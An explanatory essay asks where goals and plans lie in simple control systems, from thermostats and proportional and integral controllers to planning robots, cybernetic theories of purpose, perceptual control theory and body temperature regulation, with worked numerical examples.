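# Where goals and plans are found in simple control systems

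## What is a minimal controller, and what could "goal" and "plan" mean in one?

A control system is a set of parts that keeps some quantity, such as the temperature of a room or the speed of a car, near a particular value while conditions around it change. The part that turns measurements into commands for the machinery is the controller. Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies such systems, and its usual first example is the household thermostat. Philosophers and AI researchers also use the thermostat as an example, because it is about the simplest thing that people describe, more or less seriously, as having a goal. They say it is trying to keep the house at 20 °C. It is hard to settle whether that sentence is literally true and, if so, which part of the house makes it true. It is also hard to settle whether a thermostat has anything that could be called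 a plan.

### A thermostat and its loop

The older kind of thermostat contains a coiled strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand at different rates as they warm, so the strip bends one way in heat and the other way in cold. The coil's inner end is fixed to a post that the householder turns with a lever, and its free end carries an electrical contact. As the room cools, the free end moves until it touches a second, fixed contact. This closes a circuit, which opens a valve and lights the furnace. As the room warms, the coil moves back, the contacts separate and the furnace goes out. Moving the lever rotates the coil, so the contacts meet at a different temperature. The case shows the householder a number, such as "20", but the mechanism holds the setting only as the angle of the coil.

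Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a textbook, uses the same household furnace to introduce engineers' names for the parts of this arrangement. The house is the plant, the thing being controlled, though Pearson includes the furnace in the plant. The furnace is the actuator, the device that can change the temperature. The thermostat's bimetal coil is both the sensor and the controller. Room temperature is the controlled variable, and a disturbance is anything outside the loop that pushes it away from the setting, such as heat leaking through the walls, wind, or an open door. The setting is called the set point, or reference, and the error is the set point minus the sensed value.

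A sensor can measure something other than what people care about. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed on the other side of the wall from the thermostat. When dinner bakes on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, so the furnace stays off and the author is cold in the study.

In the textbook's example, it is 50 °F (10 °C) outside, and the set point rises from 55 to 65 °F at six in the morning. The furnace runs until the room is slightly above 65 °F, then shuts off and restarts when the room falls slightly below 65 °F, repeating this cycle for the rest of the day. In *Without models*, on the forum LessWrong, Richard Kennaway gives the whole rule as "turn on if below T1, turn off if above T2". Between the two temperatures, the output depends on whether the furnace is already burning, so even this device has one bit of memory.

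A loop is closed when the controller measures the results of its commands and responds to them. A heater on a timer, which burns for two hours every morning whatever the weather, runs in open loop. Pearson's textbook puts numbers on the difference with a car's cruise control. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a 1% uphill grade takes off 5. An open-loop controller for 65 mph sets the throttle at 6.5° and leaves it there. The car does exactly 65 on the level, 60 on a 1% grade and 55 on a 2% grade. A closed-loop controller sets the throttle at ten times the difference between 65 and the speedometer reading, and now the 1% grade costs about 0.05 mph, smaller by a factor of 101. (The price is a slight shortfall on the level, where the car does about 64.4.)

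Simple feedback has the weakness that it can correct an error only after the error has occurred. The textbook compares this to driving in thick fog, with only the road right in front of the car in view. Where engineers can see a disturbance coming, they give the controller early warning, a technique called feedforward. For example, a power station's boiler can start raising steam ahead of the evening's demand because the daily cycle is familiar.

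Even a household thermostat can seem to act with foresight. Åström and Murray (2006) point out in *Feedback Systems* that, because the furnace and the sensor both lag, a good thermostat turns the heater off before the error changes sign. In mechanical models, a small resistor warms the coil while the furnace burns, which opens the contacts early.

### One heated room

An on-off thermostat never comes to rest, which makes for untidy arithmetic. Gentler designs exist: the engineers' association IEEE lists proportional, integral and predictive thermostats as more sophisticated relatives of the two-position switch. A proportional controller makes the heat proportional to the error, and a room with one of these fits in two lines. Let T be the room's temperature in °C and let time move in steps:

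next temperature = T + 0.1(outside − T) + u

u = 0.4(20 − T)

The top line is the plant. At each step the room drifts a tenth of the way towards the outside temperature, and the heater adds u degrees. The bottom line is the controller. Its set point is 20 °C, and it adds 0.4 degrees of heating for each degree of error. Above 20 °C the formula would give a negative u, which means cooling. A heater cannot supply that, but the room does not get that warm. With 10 °C outside and a room that starts cold, the first steps are as follows.

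| Step | Temperature | Error | Command u | Drift towards outside | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 17 |
| 3 | 17 | 3 | 1.2 | −0.7 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.75 | 17.75 |

The commands shrink as the room warms, and the temperature's distance from 18 °C halves at every step. The temperature settles there, two degrees below the set point, even though nothing has broken.

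### Sense, plan, act

Åström and Murray describe the central idea of control as a loop of sensing, computation and actuation. Robotics has a very similar trio of sense, plan and act, with "plan" in place of "computation".

In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), the roboticist Erann Gat writes that the dominant view in AI until the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot's control system should have three parts. A sensing system turns raw sonar or camera data into a world model, a description of what is where. A planner takes the world model and a goal and generates a plan to achieve it. An execution system then carries out the actions in the plan. Information flows one way, from sensors to model to plan to wheels. Gat compares executing such a plan to running a computer program, which is easy compared with writing one, so any intelligence the robot has is in the planner.

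Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, was the robot that set the pattern. It was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive whiskers, and it moved among large painted blocks in half a dozen rooms. According to *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), its software stored its world model as logical statements, such as that the robot is at a certain position, a certain door is open, or a certain box is in room 2.

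The planning program STRIPS searched for a way to get from the statements that were currently true to the ones the task required. It could do this because each action came with a rule. For example, a robot can move block A from block C to block B only if A is on C and nothing is on top of A or B. The move removes "A is on C" and "B is clear" from the list of facts and adds "A is on B" and "C is clear". With enough of these rules, a program can work out, before the robot moves, what the world will look like after ten actions. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), who were on the team, described the program's product as a sequence of preprogrammed actions.

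Shakey's builders did not trust that sequence to run unattended. A program called PLANEX monitored progress, planned again from wherever things had gone wrong, and could take advantage if the robot was closer to its goal than expected. At a lower level, tables controlled single actions such as going through a doorway. The software read down a column of conditions, performed the action beside the first true one, and went back to the top. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, likens these routines to the built-in abilities of animals, such as walking and eating. Shakey was the first major planning robot, but it had many of these routines, which look much more like thermostats than planners.

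Many roboticists later turned against sense-plan-act, partly because planning was slow, but the scheme has survived. A robotics lecture at the University of Washington presents it as three boxes, which estimate the robot's state, plan a sequence of motions, and control the robot to follow the plan.

In the thermostat, "sense" is the coil bending with the temperature, and "act" is the valve opening and the gas burning. "Plan" is harder to identify. The only thing that happens between the bending and the burning is that two pieces of metal touch or, in the heated-room example, that a circuit subtracts T from 20 and multiplies the result by 0.4.

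Whether the heated room's controller plans depends on the definition. *Sense - Plan - Act*, from the documentation of the robot control program T-REX, defines planning as the stage where a computation determines which actions to execute to achieve a given goal. Taken literally, this includes the controller, because a computation determines an action that brings the room nearer to 20. Gat's description excludes it, because the controller builds no description of the room beyond one reading and puts together no series of steps to execute later.

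The Washington version is odder still, because it puts the feedback controller in the last box, "act". Caltech's driverless van Alice, which Åström and Murray describe, worked this way. A planner computed a path across the desert, and a separate feedback routine compared the van's estimated position with the desired one and adjusted the steering, throttle and brakes. In this scheme the whole thermostat, including its coil, is part of "act", and there is no planner, unless it is the person who moves the lever.

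### Candidates for the plan

The word "plan" could refer to at least three things in the heated room, and much disagreement comes from people meaning different ones.

The simplest thing that could count as a plan is the next command. At 10 °C this is 4, the only output the controller has computed at that moment. A single number is hardly a plan in ordinary English, though it would count as one under the T-REX definition.

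A command sequence is closer to what most people mean by "plan", and it is what STRIPS produced. For the room, it would be the list 4, 2.4, 1.6, 1.2, 1.0, completed before the heater comes on. A person can work out that list by hand, as the table shows, but the controller has nowhere to store it.

The remaining candidate is the control law, the rule that gives a command for every possible reading. For the room, it is the whole formula u = 0.4(20 − T). AI researchers call such a rule a policy, and some of them count it as a plan. LaValle (2020) writes in *A plan*, part of an online textbook on planning algorithms, that a plan may simply be a sequence of actions. But if nobody can predict the future states, the plan can specify actions as a function of the state instead. In *Planning to Plan*, LaValle (2020) notes that what planning researchers call a plan is sometimes called a policy or control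 law. In this sense, a thermostat's control law is a plan built in at the factory.

The control law and the command sequence are related, which can be seen by listing the full sequence of commands for every starting temperature. From 10 °C the list begins 4, 2.4, 1.6, 1.2. From 14 °C it begins 2.4, 1.6, 1.2, which is the same list without its first command. *Defining a Feedback Plan*, a section of LaValle's textbook, points out that storing all these lists is highly redundant. It is enough to store the first command for each state, apply it, see which state comes next and look up the command there. For the room, these stored first commands make up the control law.

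The list and the law are equivalent only while nothing unexpected happens. If someone opens a window during the second step and the room is at 15 °C instead of 16, the next entry in the list is still 1.6, but the law now gives 0.4 × 5, or 2.0. LaValle (2020), in *A Plan and Its Execution*, explains that in unpredictable settings, running the same plan repeatedly from the same start leads to different futures, so the plan has to map states to actions. This is a good engineering reason to prefer laws to lists, but a weaker reason to think that a law is a plan in the sense that Shakey had one, because the law for the room contains no statement about what will happen at any later step.

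### Candidates for the goal

"Goal" is just as hard to define. Its most obvious meaning is the stored value, the 20 in the formula or the angle of the coil. This meaning is useful because we can point to the value, and a householder can change it by hand.

But the room settles at 18, not 20, and if a goal is whatever a system reliably ends up at, then 18 could count as the goal. That value isn't stored anywhere; it results from the controller and the room together. Someone who watched the thermometer for a week without opening the thermostat would never guess 20.

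The people involved also have goals. The householder who set the lever may want a warm study, or may only want to keep the pipes from freezing. Kennaway insists on distinguishing such goals from the controller's. In Kennaway's view, the designer and the controller are both "goal-seeking entities" whose goals overlap, since the designer built the controller to control what it controls, but they pursue those goals in different ways. Someone who thinks that only people have goals will agree that the designer is goal-seeking but not that the controller is.

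A controller can bring its reading to the required value and still fail badly at what the people who set the task wanted, even when the controller is a human being. Pearson's textbook repeats a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to control the temperature of a critical part of the process by hand, keeping the reading below 300°. On a routine inspection, the supervisor noticed that the batch was dangerously hot and found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap to bring it down to 300°, which corrected the reading but did not cool the batch. They got out just before the explosion.

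## If a controller has a set point, is that its goal?

Of the things that might count as a thermostat's goal, the stored value is the easiest to find, because you can open the thermostat and reach it. According to Kennaway, an old mechanical thermostat stores this value in the position of the contacts beside the bimetal strip.

However, the position of a contact does not heat the room by itself. Kennaway adds that the temperature moves towards the goal because of how the action depends on the difference between them. If someone cuts the wire to the furnace, the contacts stay where they were and the room goes cold. If someone rewires the thermostat so that the furnace burns when the room is too warm, a room slightly above 20 °C gets hotter and a room slightly below it gets colder. In both cases the set point is still 20 °C but the room's temperature no longer approaches it, so if a stored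 value is a goal, it is one only because of how the rest of the loop uses it.

### Why the room settles at 18

In the heated room, with 10 °C outside, the set point is 20 °C but the temperature settles at 18 °C. The temperature holds steady only when the heater adds as much heat in each step as the room loses. At 20 °C the room would lose 0.1 × 10 = 1 degree a step, but the error would be zero, so the heater would be off. At 18 °C the room loses 0.8 degrees a step, and the error of 2 degrees produces 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 degrees of heating, which balances the loss. Because the heater runs only when there is an error, the temperature must stay below the set point for the room to keep receiving heat. Engineers call this shortfall steady-state offset.

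Setting the heat gained equal to the heat lost gives a formula for where the room ends up:

resting temperature = 0.8 × set point + 0.2 × outside temperature

The room settles at 16 °C on a freezing day and at 19 °C when it is 15 °C outside. If this thermostat's goal is the temperature at which the room settles, then its goal changes with the weather.

A stronger response shrinks the offset without removing it. If the controller multiplies the error by k instead of 0.4, the offset is 1/(k + 0.1) degrees, so k = 0.9 leaves the room one degree short. When k reaches 1.9, each correction overshoots the resting temperature by as much as the room had been short of it, so the temperature never stops swinging. The room settles only if k is below 1.9, so a controller of this kind always leaves it more than half a degree short of 20.

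A householder who wants 20 °C can get it by turning the dial to 22.5 °C, since the formula then gives 18 + 2 = 20. The set point is now a temperature that nobody wants. If the outside temperature falls to 0 °C, the room drops back to 18 °C.

Integral action is the engineers' usual cure. The controller keeps a running total, I, and adds it to the command:

u = 0.4 × error + I

At each step, I grows by 0.1 × error. Suppose the room has already settled at 18 when somebody switches this on, and I starts at zero.

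| Step | Temperature | Error | Running total I | Command u | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 18 |
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 1.12 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 18.83 |
| 4 | 18.83 | 1.17 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 19.15 |

By step 9 the room is at 19.93. It then goes over 20 by less than a tenth of a degree and settles back.

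It can settle nowhere else. At rest nothing changes from one step to the next, and that includes I. But I changes by 0.1 × error, so the error has to be zero. The heater then runs on I alone, which has reached 1.0, exactly what the room loses in a step. With 0 °C outside, I would reach 2.0 and the room would still end at 20. (Because I comes to match the heat loss, some theorists call an integrator a model of the disturbance.)

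With integral action, the stored value and the settling value are the same number, which makes 20 a much better candidate for the goal. People who write about thermostats often assume that the two values match. The neuroscientist Henry Yin calls the thermostat "a teleological machine", meaning one directed towards an end. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin (2013) says that if the room is at 10 °C and someone sets the dial to 25, the room will eventually reach 25. This is true with integral action, but with the proportional controller and 10 °C outside, the room stops at 22.

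### Purpose as a final condition

The claim that some machines have purposes of their own, not just their makers', became prominent during the Second World War. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purpose by how an object and its surroundings affect each other, ignoring how the object works inside. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event.

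Their classification starts with all behaviour and divides it repeatedly. Each row of the table divides the left-hand class in the row above.

| Division | What decides it | Example on the left | Example on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy for its output | A torpedo under power | A thrown object |
| Purposeful or purposeless | Whether the behaviour is directed to a final condition | A target-seeking torpedo | A roulette wheel |
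| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour on the way | A machine steering by the light of its target | A frog striking at a fly |
| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object extrapolates the goal's path | A cat running to where a mouse will be | An amoeba following a source |

Predictions can be of different orders. A cat chasing a mouse has to predict only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target. A clock has no purpose in this scheme, even though its maker had one, because its hands don't move towards any particular final condition. A gun has no purpose either, because it can be fired at random as easily as at a target.

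Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour under negative feedback, where the object's distance from the goal controls what it does. A thermostat with its furnace, which they do not discuss, fits easily into their scheme as active, purposeful, controlled by feedback and non-predictive.

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the error as the difference between the object's present state and the final state that people interpret as its purpose. This definition assumes that a feedback system ends up at the value from which it measures its error, which is true only with integral action. In the room with proportional control, the heater responds to the distance from 20 degrees, but the room settles at 18.

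In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau uses a marble in a bowl to argue against defining goal-directedness as reliable return to some state. The marble returns to the bottom after any small push, so the definition has to count it as goal-directed, and Bedau thinks nobody would. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble as passive, since all its energy comes from the push. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive. Only active behaviour can be purposeful in their scheme, so a vulture gliding towards a carcass has no purpose until it flaps its wings.

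### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the definitions used by Rosenblueth and colleagues. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that a perfectly still object therefore exhibits behaviour whenever the things around it move. He also complained that they never define "correlation", and took them to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. That reading damages their account, because even a car that runs out of petrol comes to rest in a definite spatial relationship to the nearest lamp post.

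Two of the three, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They asked readers to imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They then asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being drives it or mechanical sense organs and controls do. Cziko (2000) quotes the passage in *The Engineering of Purpose*.

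They also answered people who think that a machine's purpose is merely its designer's purpose. According to Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, they pointed out that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent victims, which its designer never intended. If the weapon's behaviour is directed at those victims, that direction cannot have come from the designer's intentions.

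In the rejoinder, Taylor conceded that the reply had cleared up some difficulties, and supplied the positive account that the two had accused Taylor of leaving out. On this account, purposive behaviour requires a desire for something still in the future and a belief, which can be tacit, that the behaviour will help bring it about. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The debate was not new, and Taylor noted that the philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed virtually the same thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

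The car example supports Rosenblueth and Wiener less than they seem to have hoped. It shows that a description from the outside can be the same with or without a driver, but Taylor could agree, since such a description leaves out the desire and the belief. However, Taylor's notion of belief is so loose that it is hard to exclude machines. If a man's sitting down counts as believing in the chair, it isn't obvious why a thermostat's lighting a furnace doesn't count as believing in the furnace. An electrician can also find the 20 in the heated room's controller without appealing to human purposes. He can trace the circuit to the point where it subtracts the reading from something, though this doesn't settle whether the 20 should be called a goal.

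### The missing mouse

Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that, for an object to attain a goal, "some signals from the goal" must reach it at some time. This condition fits a torpedo that follows the sound of its target, but it fits a thermostat poorly. If the thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 10 °C, there is no 20 °C room to produce a signal, and the thermostat's coil responds only to the current temperature.

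Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole. If the hole is empty, there is no mouse to send signals, and the cat will not end up with one. Yet most people would say that the cat is after a mouse. People also search for things that have never existed, as alchemists did for the philosopher's stone. Scheffler adds that the crouching does not show whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or some other meal.

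Tugby thinks that the best hope for a purely behavioural account is to define a goal by what the animal would do, but shows that this definition easily fails. On this account, a cat is after a mouse because it would chase one if it appeared. But suppose that the cat prefers salmon, and that its owner would put some down at the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then not chase the mouse, although a mouse is what it is waiting for now. The account also counts things that are not the cat's goal. The cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, even though it is not waiting for cream.

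It is hard to repair this account by saying that the cat would catch the mouse if no obstacle got in the way. A complete list of obstacles might never end, and if "obstacle" just means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the statement is trivially true. Tugby suggests that we stop trying to reduce goal-directedness to anything else and consider it a real property of certain systems, something like a power. That may be right about cats, but in a thermostat the set point is a much more obvious place to look for a goal.

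### The goal as a reference signal

The alternative is to place the goal inside the system, where it can exist whether or not the mouse does. William Powers, who trained in physics and electrical engineering, based a psychological theory on this idea, which he developed from the 1950s onwards and called perceptual control theory. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) blames part of the earlier confusion on a diagram.

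In a 1948 book, Wiener drew the control loop with an arrow marked "input" coming in from the left. The arrow represents the reference signal, but psychologists read it as a stimulus picked up by the senses. Sensory information actually enters on the feedback path. Engineers draw the reference signal as an input because a person will set it. In an animal, processes inside the body set it, and nobody outside can adjust it. Powers writes that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose."

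This view can explain the cat at the empty mousehole. If the cat's nervous system holds a reference for having caught a mouse, the cat acts on the difference between that reference and what it currently senses, and no mouse has to be there. The same is true of a thermostat whose furnace has broken down. The room will never reach 20 °C, but the contacts are still set for 20 and still close. The integral controller would keep adding to I for as long as the room stayed cold. Cziko stresses in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, another chapter of his book (2000), that the reference, the reading and the difference between them all exist now. The future therefore doesn't have to cause anything in the present, which was the traditional worry about explaining things by their ends.

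This account is still unconfirmed for the cat, because nobody has identified the mouse-catching signal in a cat's brain. A thermostat has a part that anyone can point to, but it is unclear whether that part represents a goal. Some philosophers have argued that every goal-directed system contains an inner representation of its goal, and Tugby objects that it is hard to see how simple systems could literally have one. Powers's theory doesn't depend on settling this, at least for the thermostat, because a contact in the right place works whether or not it represents anything.

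Powers insists that control systems control their inputs and not their outputs, so on this theory the goal of a thermostat set to 20 degrees is a sensor reading of 20. The householder's goal is a warm room, and the two goals coincide only while the reading matches the room's temperature. If someone puts a candle near the sensor, so that it reads 3 degrees too high, a loop with integral action comes to rest when the reading is 20 and the room is at 17. The controller has then reached its set point, but the room is too cold for the people in it. The ovens behind the textbook author's wall had the same effect. Powers observes that an artificial controller is useful only if its input depends strictly on the thing the user wants controlled, and if the user protects that input from every other influence.

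Powers makes the same point about experiments in which a volunteer uses a lever to keep a moving mark on a target line. The experimenter calls any gap between the mark and the line an error. But the volunteer could just as well keep the mark a fixed distance to one side, as a pilot can hold the artificial horizon above its centre line while deliberately losing height. The experimenter can then only stop and persuade the volunteer to adopt a different reference, whereas a thermostat's user can change its set point directly with the lever on its case.

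Writers in this tradition differ over how much it matters where a set point comes from. Powers's sentence about purpose covers only natural reference signals, and Yin calls the internal origin of those signals the chief difference between organisms and existing machines. But Cziko says that a car's cruise control has a goal or purpose, which the driver supplies by pressing a button. In *Living Control Systems*, the psychologist Richard Marken likewise says that thermostats and organisms both act to achieve "intended or goal results" despite disturbances.

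The generous usage seems better for asking whether the set point guides the loop, because the heater responds to a set point of 20 in the same way whoever chose it. Who chose it is relevant to whose goal it is. A taxi driver taking a passenger to the station is pursuing the goal of getting there, even though the passenger chose the station.

### Loops that set the references of other loops

Powers proposes that in an organism, another control loop sets the reference, as the householder's hand did. This higher loop compares its own reading with its own reference, as any loop does, but its output goes to the comparator of a lower loop instead of to a muscle, and serves as the lower loop's reference. In *Perceptual Control Theory*, Powers (2011) describes the full model as many such loops working in parallel and in layers. According to Cziko, Powers suggested eleven levels for human beings.

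The householder who turned the dial to 22.5 was acting as the higher loop. The householder's reference was a room temperature of 20 °C, the reading was 18 °C, and the output was a new position for the dial. The thermostat's set point was only the householder's means of getting the room to 20 °C, which explains how a working controller could have a set point of 22.5 without anybody wanting that temperature.

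Cziko gives fever as an example from the body. A person coming down with a fever may already be warmer than normal but still feel cold, shiver and reach for a blanket. This makes sense if the reference for body temperature has risen and the body is still below it. When the fever breaks, the reference drops back and the person sweats until body temperature has dropped to match. Cziko acknowledges that physiologists do not fully understand how the body resets the reference, but the shivering is good evidence that it does, because a failure of cooling alone would not make a hot person shiver.

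In another of Cziko's examples, one person holds an arm straight out and agrees to drop it as soon as a second person pushes down on the hand. The arm briefly resists the push, even though the first person intends to lower it. According to Cziko, the lower loop is still holding the arm at the old reference and counters the push before the higher loop can send a new one. The result supports some kind of layering, but any fast reflex beneath a slower decision would produce the same resistance, so it is little evidence for Powers's particular hierarchy.

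Computer simulations are stronger evidence that the arrangement could work. In one of Powers's programs, a simulated arm uses seven simple loops to keep its fingertip on a moving target. Three loops each measure one component of the distance between fingertip and target, with a reference of zero. Their outputs are the references for three lower loops, which control two angles at the shoulder and one at the elbow. The seventh keeps the arm's owner facing the target. The program never calculates in advance which joint angles will put the fingertip on the target. As the target moves, the references for the three lower loops keep changing, while those for the three loops above them stay at zero.

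Most psychologists have not adopted the theory. A reviewer in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, wondered whether it could start a scientific revolution or was a "radical, but ultimately hollow, idea" with a cult-like following. But the idea that goals are reference signals does not depend on the theory's larger ambition. Engineers build controllers in which one loop sets the set point of another without relying on any view of psychology.

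### What sets the topmost reference?

Unless a hierarchy of control loops goes on forever, its highest reference must come from somewhere other than a higher loop. Cziko gives the example of a man who walks to the corner shop to buy a newspaper. He wants to check share prices, which he does to build up his savings so that he can retire comfortably at sixty. If someone keeps asking why, eventually the only answer is "because". At that point, Cziko turns from the individual's control loops to evolution.

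Powers (2009), in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, describes loops that keep the body alive and underlie everything a person learns, such as those that control blood glucose. Their set points are either genetically fixed or vary with signals from the brain. If glucose stays too low for too long, higher systems register hunger and the animal looks for food by whatever methods it has learned. If those fail, the food-seeking systems change at random until the animal finds food or starves. Powers calls this reorganisation. Unlike reward-based learning, in which good results make behaviour persist, reorganisation changes behaviour when results are bad.

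For twenty years Powers had no good reply to the objection that random change would be too slow. He found one in the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in a straight line and then tumbles into a new direction at random. It tumbles at once when the concentration of something attractive is falling, and delays the next tumble when the concentration is rising, so it spends most of its time swimming toward higher concentrations without steering. Powers applied this method to a simulated arm with 14 control loops, each of which at first moved all 14 joints. The program changed the strengths of the 196 connections at random, more often when errors were growing, until most of the unwanted connections had faded and each loop controlled its own joint.

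This is an impressive result about how a system can learn to meet its references. It doesn't explain where the references come from, because Powers's simulation started with the variables to be controlled already chosen. The theory's only explanation for the topmost references is that genes set them.

Powers was wary of assuming another set point behind the genes. Programmers who simulate evolution often let an organism survive if it has moved closer to some target. Powers objected that this builds in knowledge of a goal state that real organisms were not thought to have, and does not explain what set the goal. If natural selection has no target, the chain of references ends at values that were not chosen as a means to a further goal.

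A thermostat whose dial was glued at 20 in the factory is in a similar position, since its reference was set when it was made and no higher loop adjusts it. Someone who accepts an animal's inherited references as goals cannot reject the thermostat's just because nothing inside the device chose 20. A better reason might be that an animal dies if its glucose stays wrong for long enough, while a thermostat is not harmed by a freezing house. But defining a goal as a reference signal leaves out that difference, so anyone who thinks it decisive needs a different definition.

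## Can a system have a goal that is stored nowhere?

Some systems hold a quantity fairly steady even though no part of them stores the value it settles at. In 1977 the psychologists David Wirtshafter and John Davis used a thought experiment to ask whether body weight might work this way. Geary (2018) reports in *Ingestive Classics* that they called this a "settling-point" system, meaning one with negative feedback but no set point.

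### A room with two devices

Suppose the householder replaces the thermostat with two unconnected devices. A heater runs only below 19 °C and adds 0.4(19 − T) degrees a step. A cooler runs only above 22 °C and removes 0.4(T − 22) degrees a step. The room still drifts a tenth of the way towards the outside temperature at each step.

| Outside | Drift per step at rest | Device running | Room settles at |
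|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.72 | Heater, +0.72 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 0 | Neither | 20 |
| 30 | +0.64 | Cooler, −0.64 | 23.6 |

A difference of 20 degrees outdoors becomes a difference of 6.4 degrees indoors, so something is regulating this room, but it is much harder to say what the goal is. The devices store 19 and 22, but the room settles at neither on any of these days. The 20 on the mild day is the outdoor temperature, which the room would reach with both devices unplugged. The midpoint, 20.5, is stored nowhere, and the room does not tend towards it. The 17.2 on the cold day depends on the heater's strength as well as its threshold. If the heater added 0.9 degrees per degree of shortfall instead of 0.4, the room would settle at 18.1 with the threshold still at 19.

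The range from 19 to 22 is a better candidate, because the devices push the temperature towards it from either side and do nothing inside it. But the heater would work the same way without the cooler, so it seems most accurate to say that there are two goals, "at least 19" and "at most 22", and that on a cold day the room falls short of the first.

Temperature readings alone cannot show whether there are two controllers or one. A single controller with a set point of 20.5 that ignored errors smaller than 1.5 degrees could produce exactly the same temperatures. Adjusting the controls can distinguish them. Turning the single controller's dial moves both limits together, but with two devices the householder can lower the heater's limit to 17 and leave the cooler alone. The room then settles at 15.6 on the cold day and still at 23.6 on the hot one. Physiologists have found evidence of this kind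 in animals.

### The thermostat in the brain

In the older account, the human body regulates its temperature much as a household thermostat regulates a room's. *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* (Lim, 2020) describes a "thermostat" in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. It combines signals from the skin and the body's core and compares them with a set point of about 36.8 °C, give or take half a degree. If the core is too cold, the brain increases heat production and narrows the blood vessels of the skin. If the core is too warm, those vessels widen and the person sweats.

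There was good evidence for placing the controller in the hypothalamus. Warming or cooling a mammal's hypothalamus by about 1 °C can produce the full range of automatic responses to heat or cold. Some of its neurons change their firing rate with temperature and others do not, so researchers naturally supposed that the steady ones supplied the reference signal. Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology*, along with the observations that did not fit. The temperature of an unrestrained pig's hypothalamus can drift by a whole degree without any apparent response, although experimenters can provoke a response by changing it a few tenths of a degree. Some mammals can also cool the hypothalamus while the rest of the core stays warm, so its temperature cannot be the only one that the body regulates.

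These observations count against a thermostat that senses only the temperature of the hypothalamus, but they do not rule out a single controller that uses many sensors. Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, rejects that too. On this account, each response, such as shivering or sweating, has its own control loop, with its own nerve pathways, and is triggered by its own combination of skin and core temperatures. Nothing computes an overall body temperature or compares it with a target. Body temperature settles at a "balance point" that results from all the loops acting together.

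Romanovsky's best evidence is that the thresholds can move separately. When bacterial toxins send an animal into shock, the hypothalamic temperature that triggers extra heat production falls by 2 °C, while the temperature at which the tail's blood vessels widen falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all. This is like turning down a room's heater without adjusting its cooler. Critics reply that an animal in shock must keep its vessels narrow to maintain blood pressure, so it can't use them for cooling. Romanovsky answers that the reason doesn't matter if the thresholds can move independently. A defender of the older view could give the single controller a separate adjustment for each response, but then its one set point would no longer determine when anything switches on.

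Evidence from brain damage suggests the same thing. In six different tests, rats still sought warmth or cold after damage to the preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus that the automatic responses to temperature depend on. If a single controller in that area ran both the automatic responses and the behaviour, the damage should have ended the behaviour.

Romanovsky adds that nobody has found the network that was supposed to coordinate the responses. Such a network may not be needed. The heater and cooler in the room never run together because the heater's limit, 19, is below the cooler's, 22. If someone set the heater's limit to 23, both would run indefinitely on a mild day, holding the room at about 22.2 and wasting fuel. In *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, Imeri (2017), a physiologist who used to teach the thermostat version, finds the same idea convincing for the body. The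 body reaches the thresholds for responses that use little energy, such as narrowing the skin's blood vessels, early on, and starts those that use more, such as shivering, only if the earlier ones have failed.

### Fever under each account

Fever was one of the older account's successes, because a raised set point explains why a patient who is already warm shivers. A marathon runner can be just as hot but sweats, because the runner's set point has not moved.

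As Imeri explains, the newer account replaces the raised set point with raised thresholds. Suppose both limits in the two-device room rise by two degrees on the cold day. The room is still at 17.2 at first, but the heater's output jumps from 0.72 to 1.52, and the temperature climbs to 18.8. The runner is like the room on the hot day, when the limits have not changed and the cooler is working hard. A patient's shivering therefore shows that something has shifted, but it could be one reference or several thresholds.

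Separate loops don't by themselves explain why the defences against heat and cold shift together. If only the heater's limit rose, the cooler would start to counteract it. *Prostaglandin E2 production in the brainstem parabrachial nucleus facilitates the febrile response* (Blomqvist, 2024) describes a possible mechanism. Prostaglandin E2, which produces fever by acting on the preoptic area, also acts on a brainstem relay that carries temperature signals to that area, and this appears to hold back the defence against heat. One chemical acting in two places could therefore move several thresholds without a central setting.

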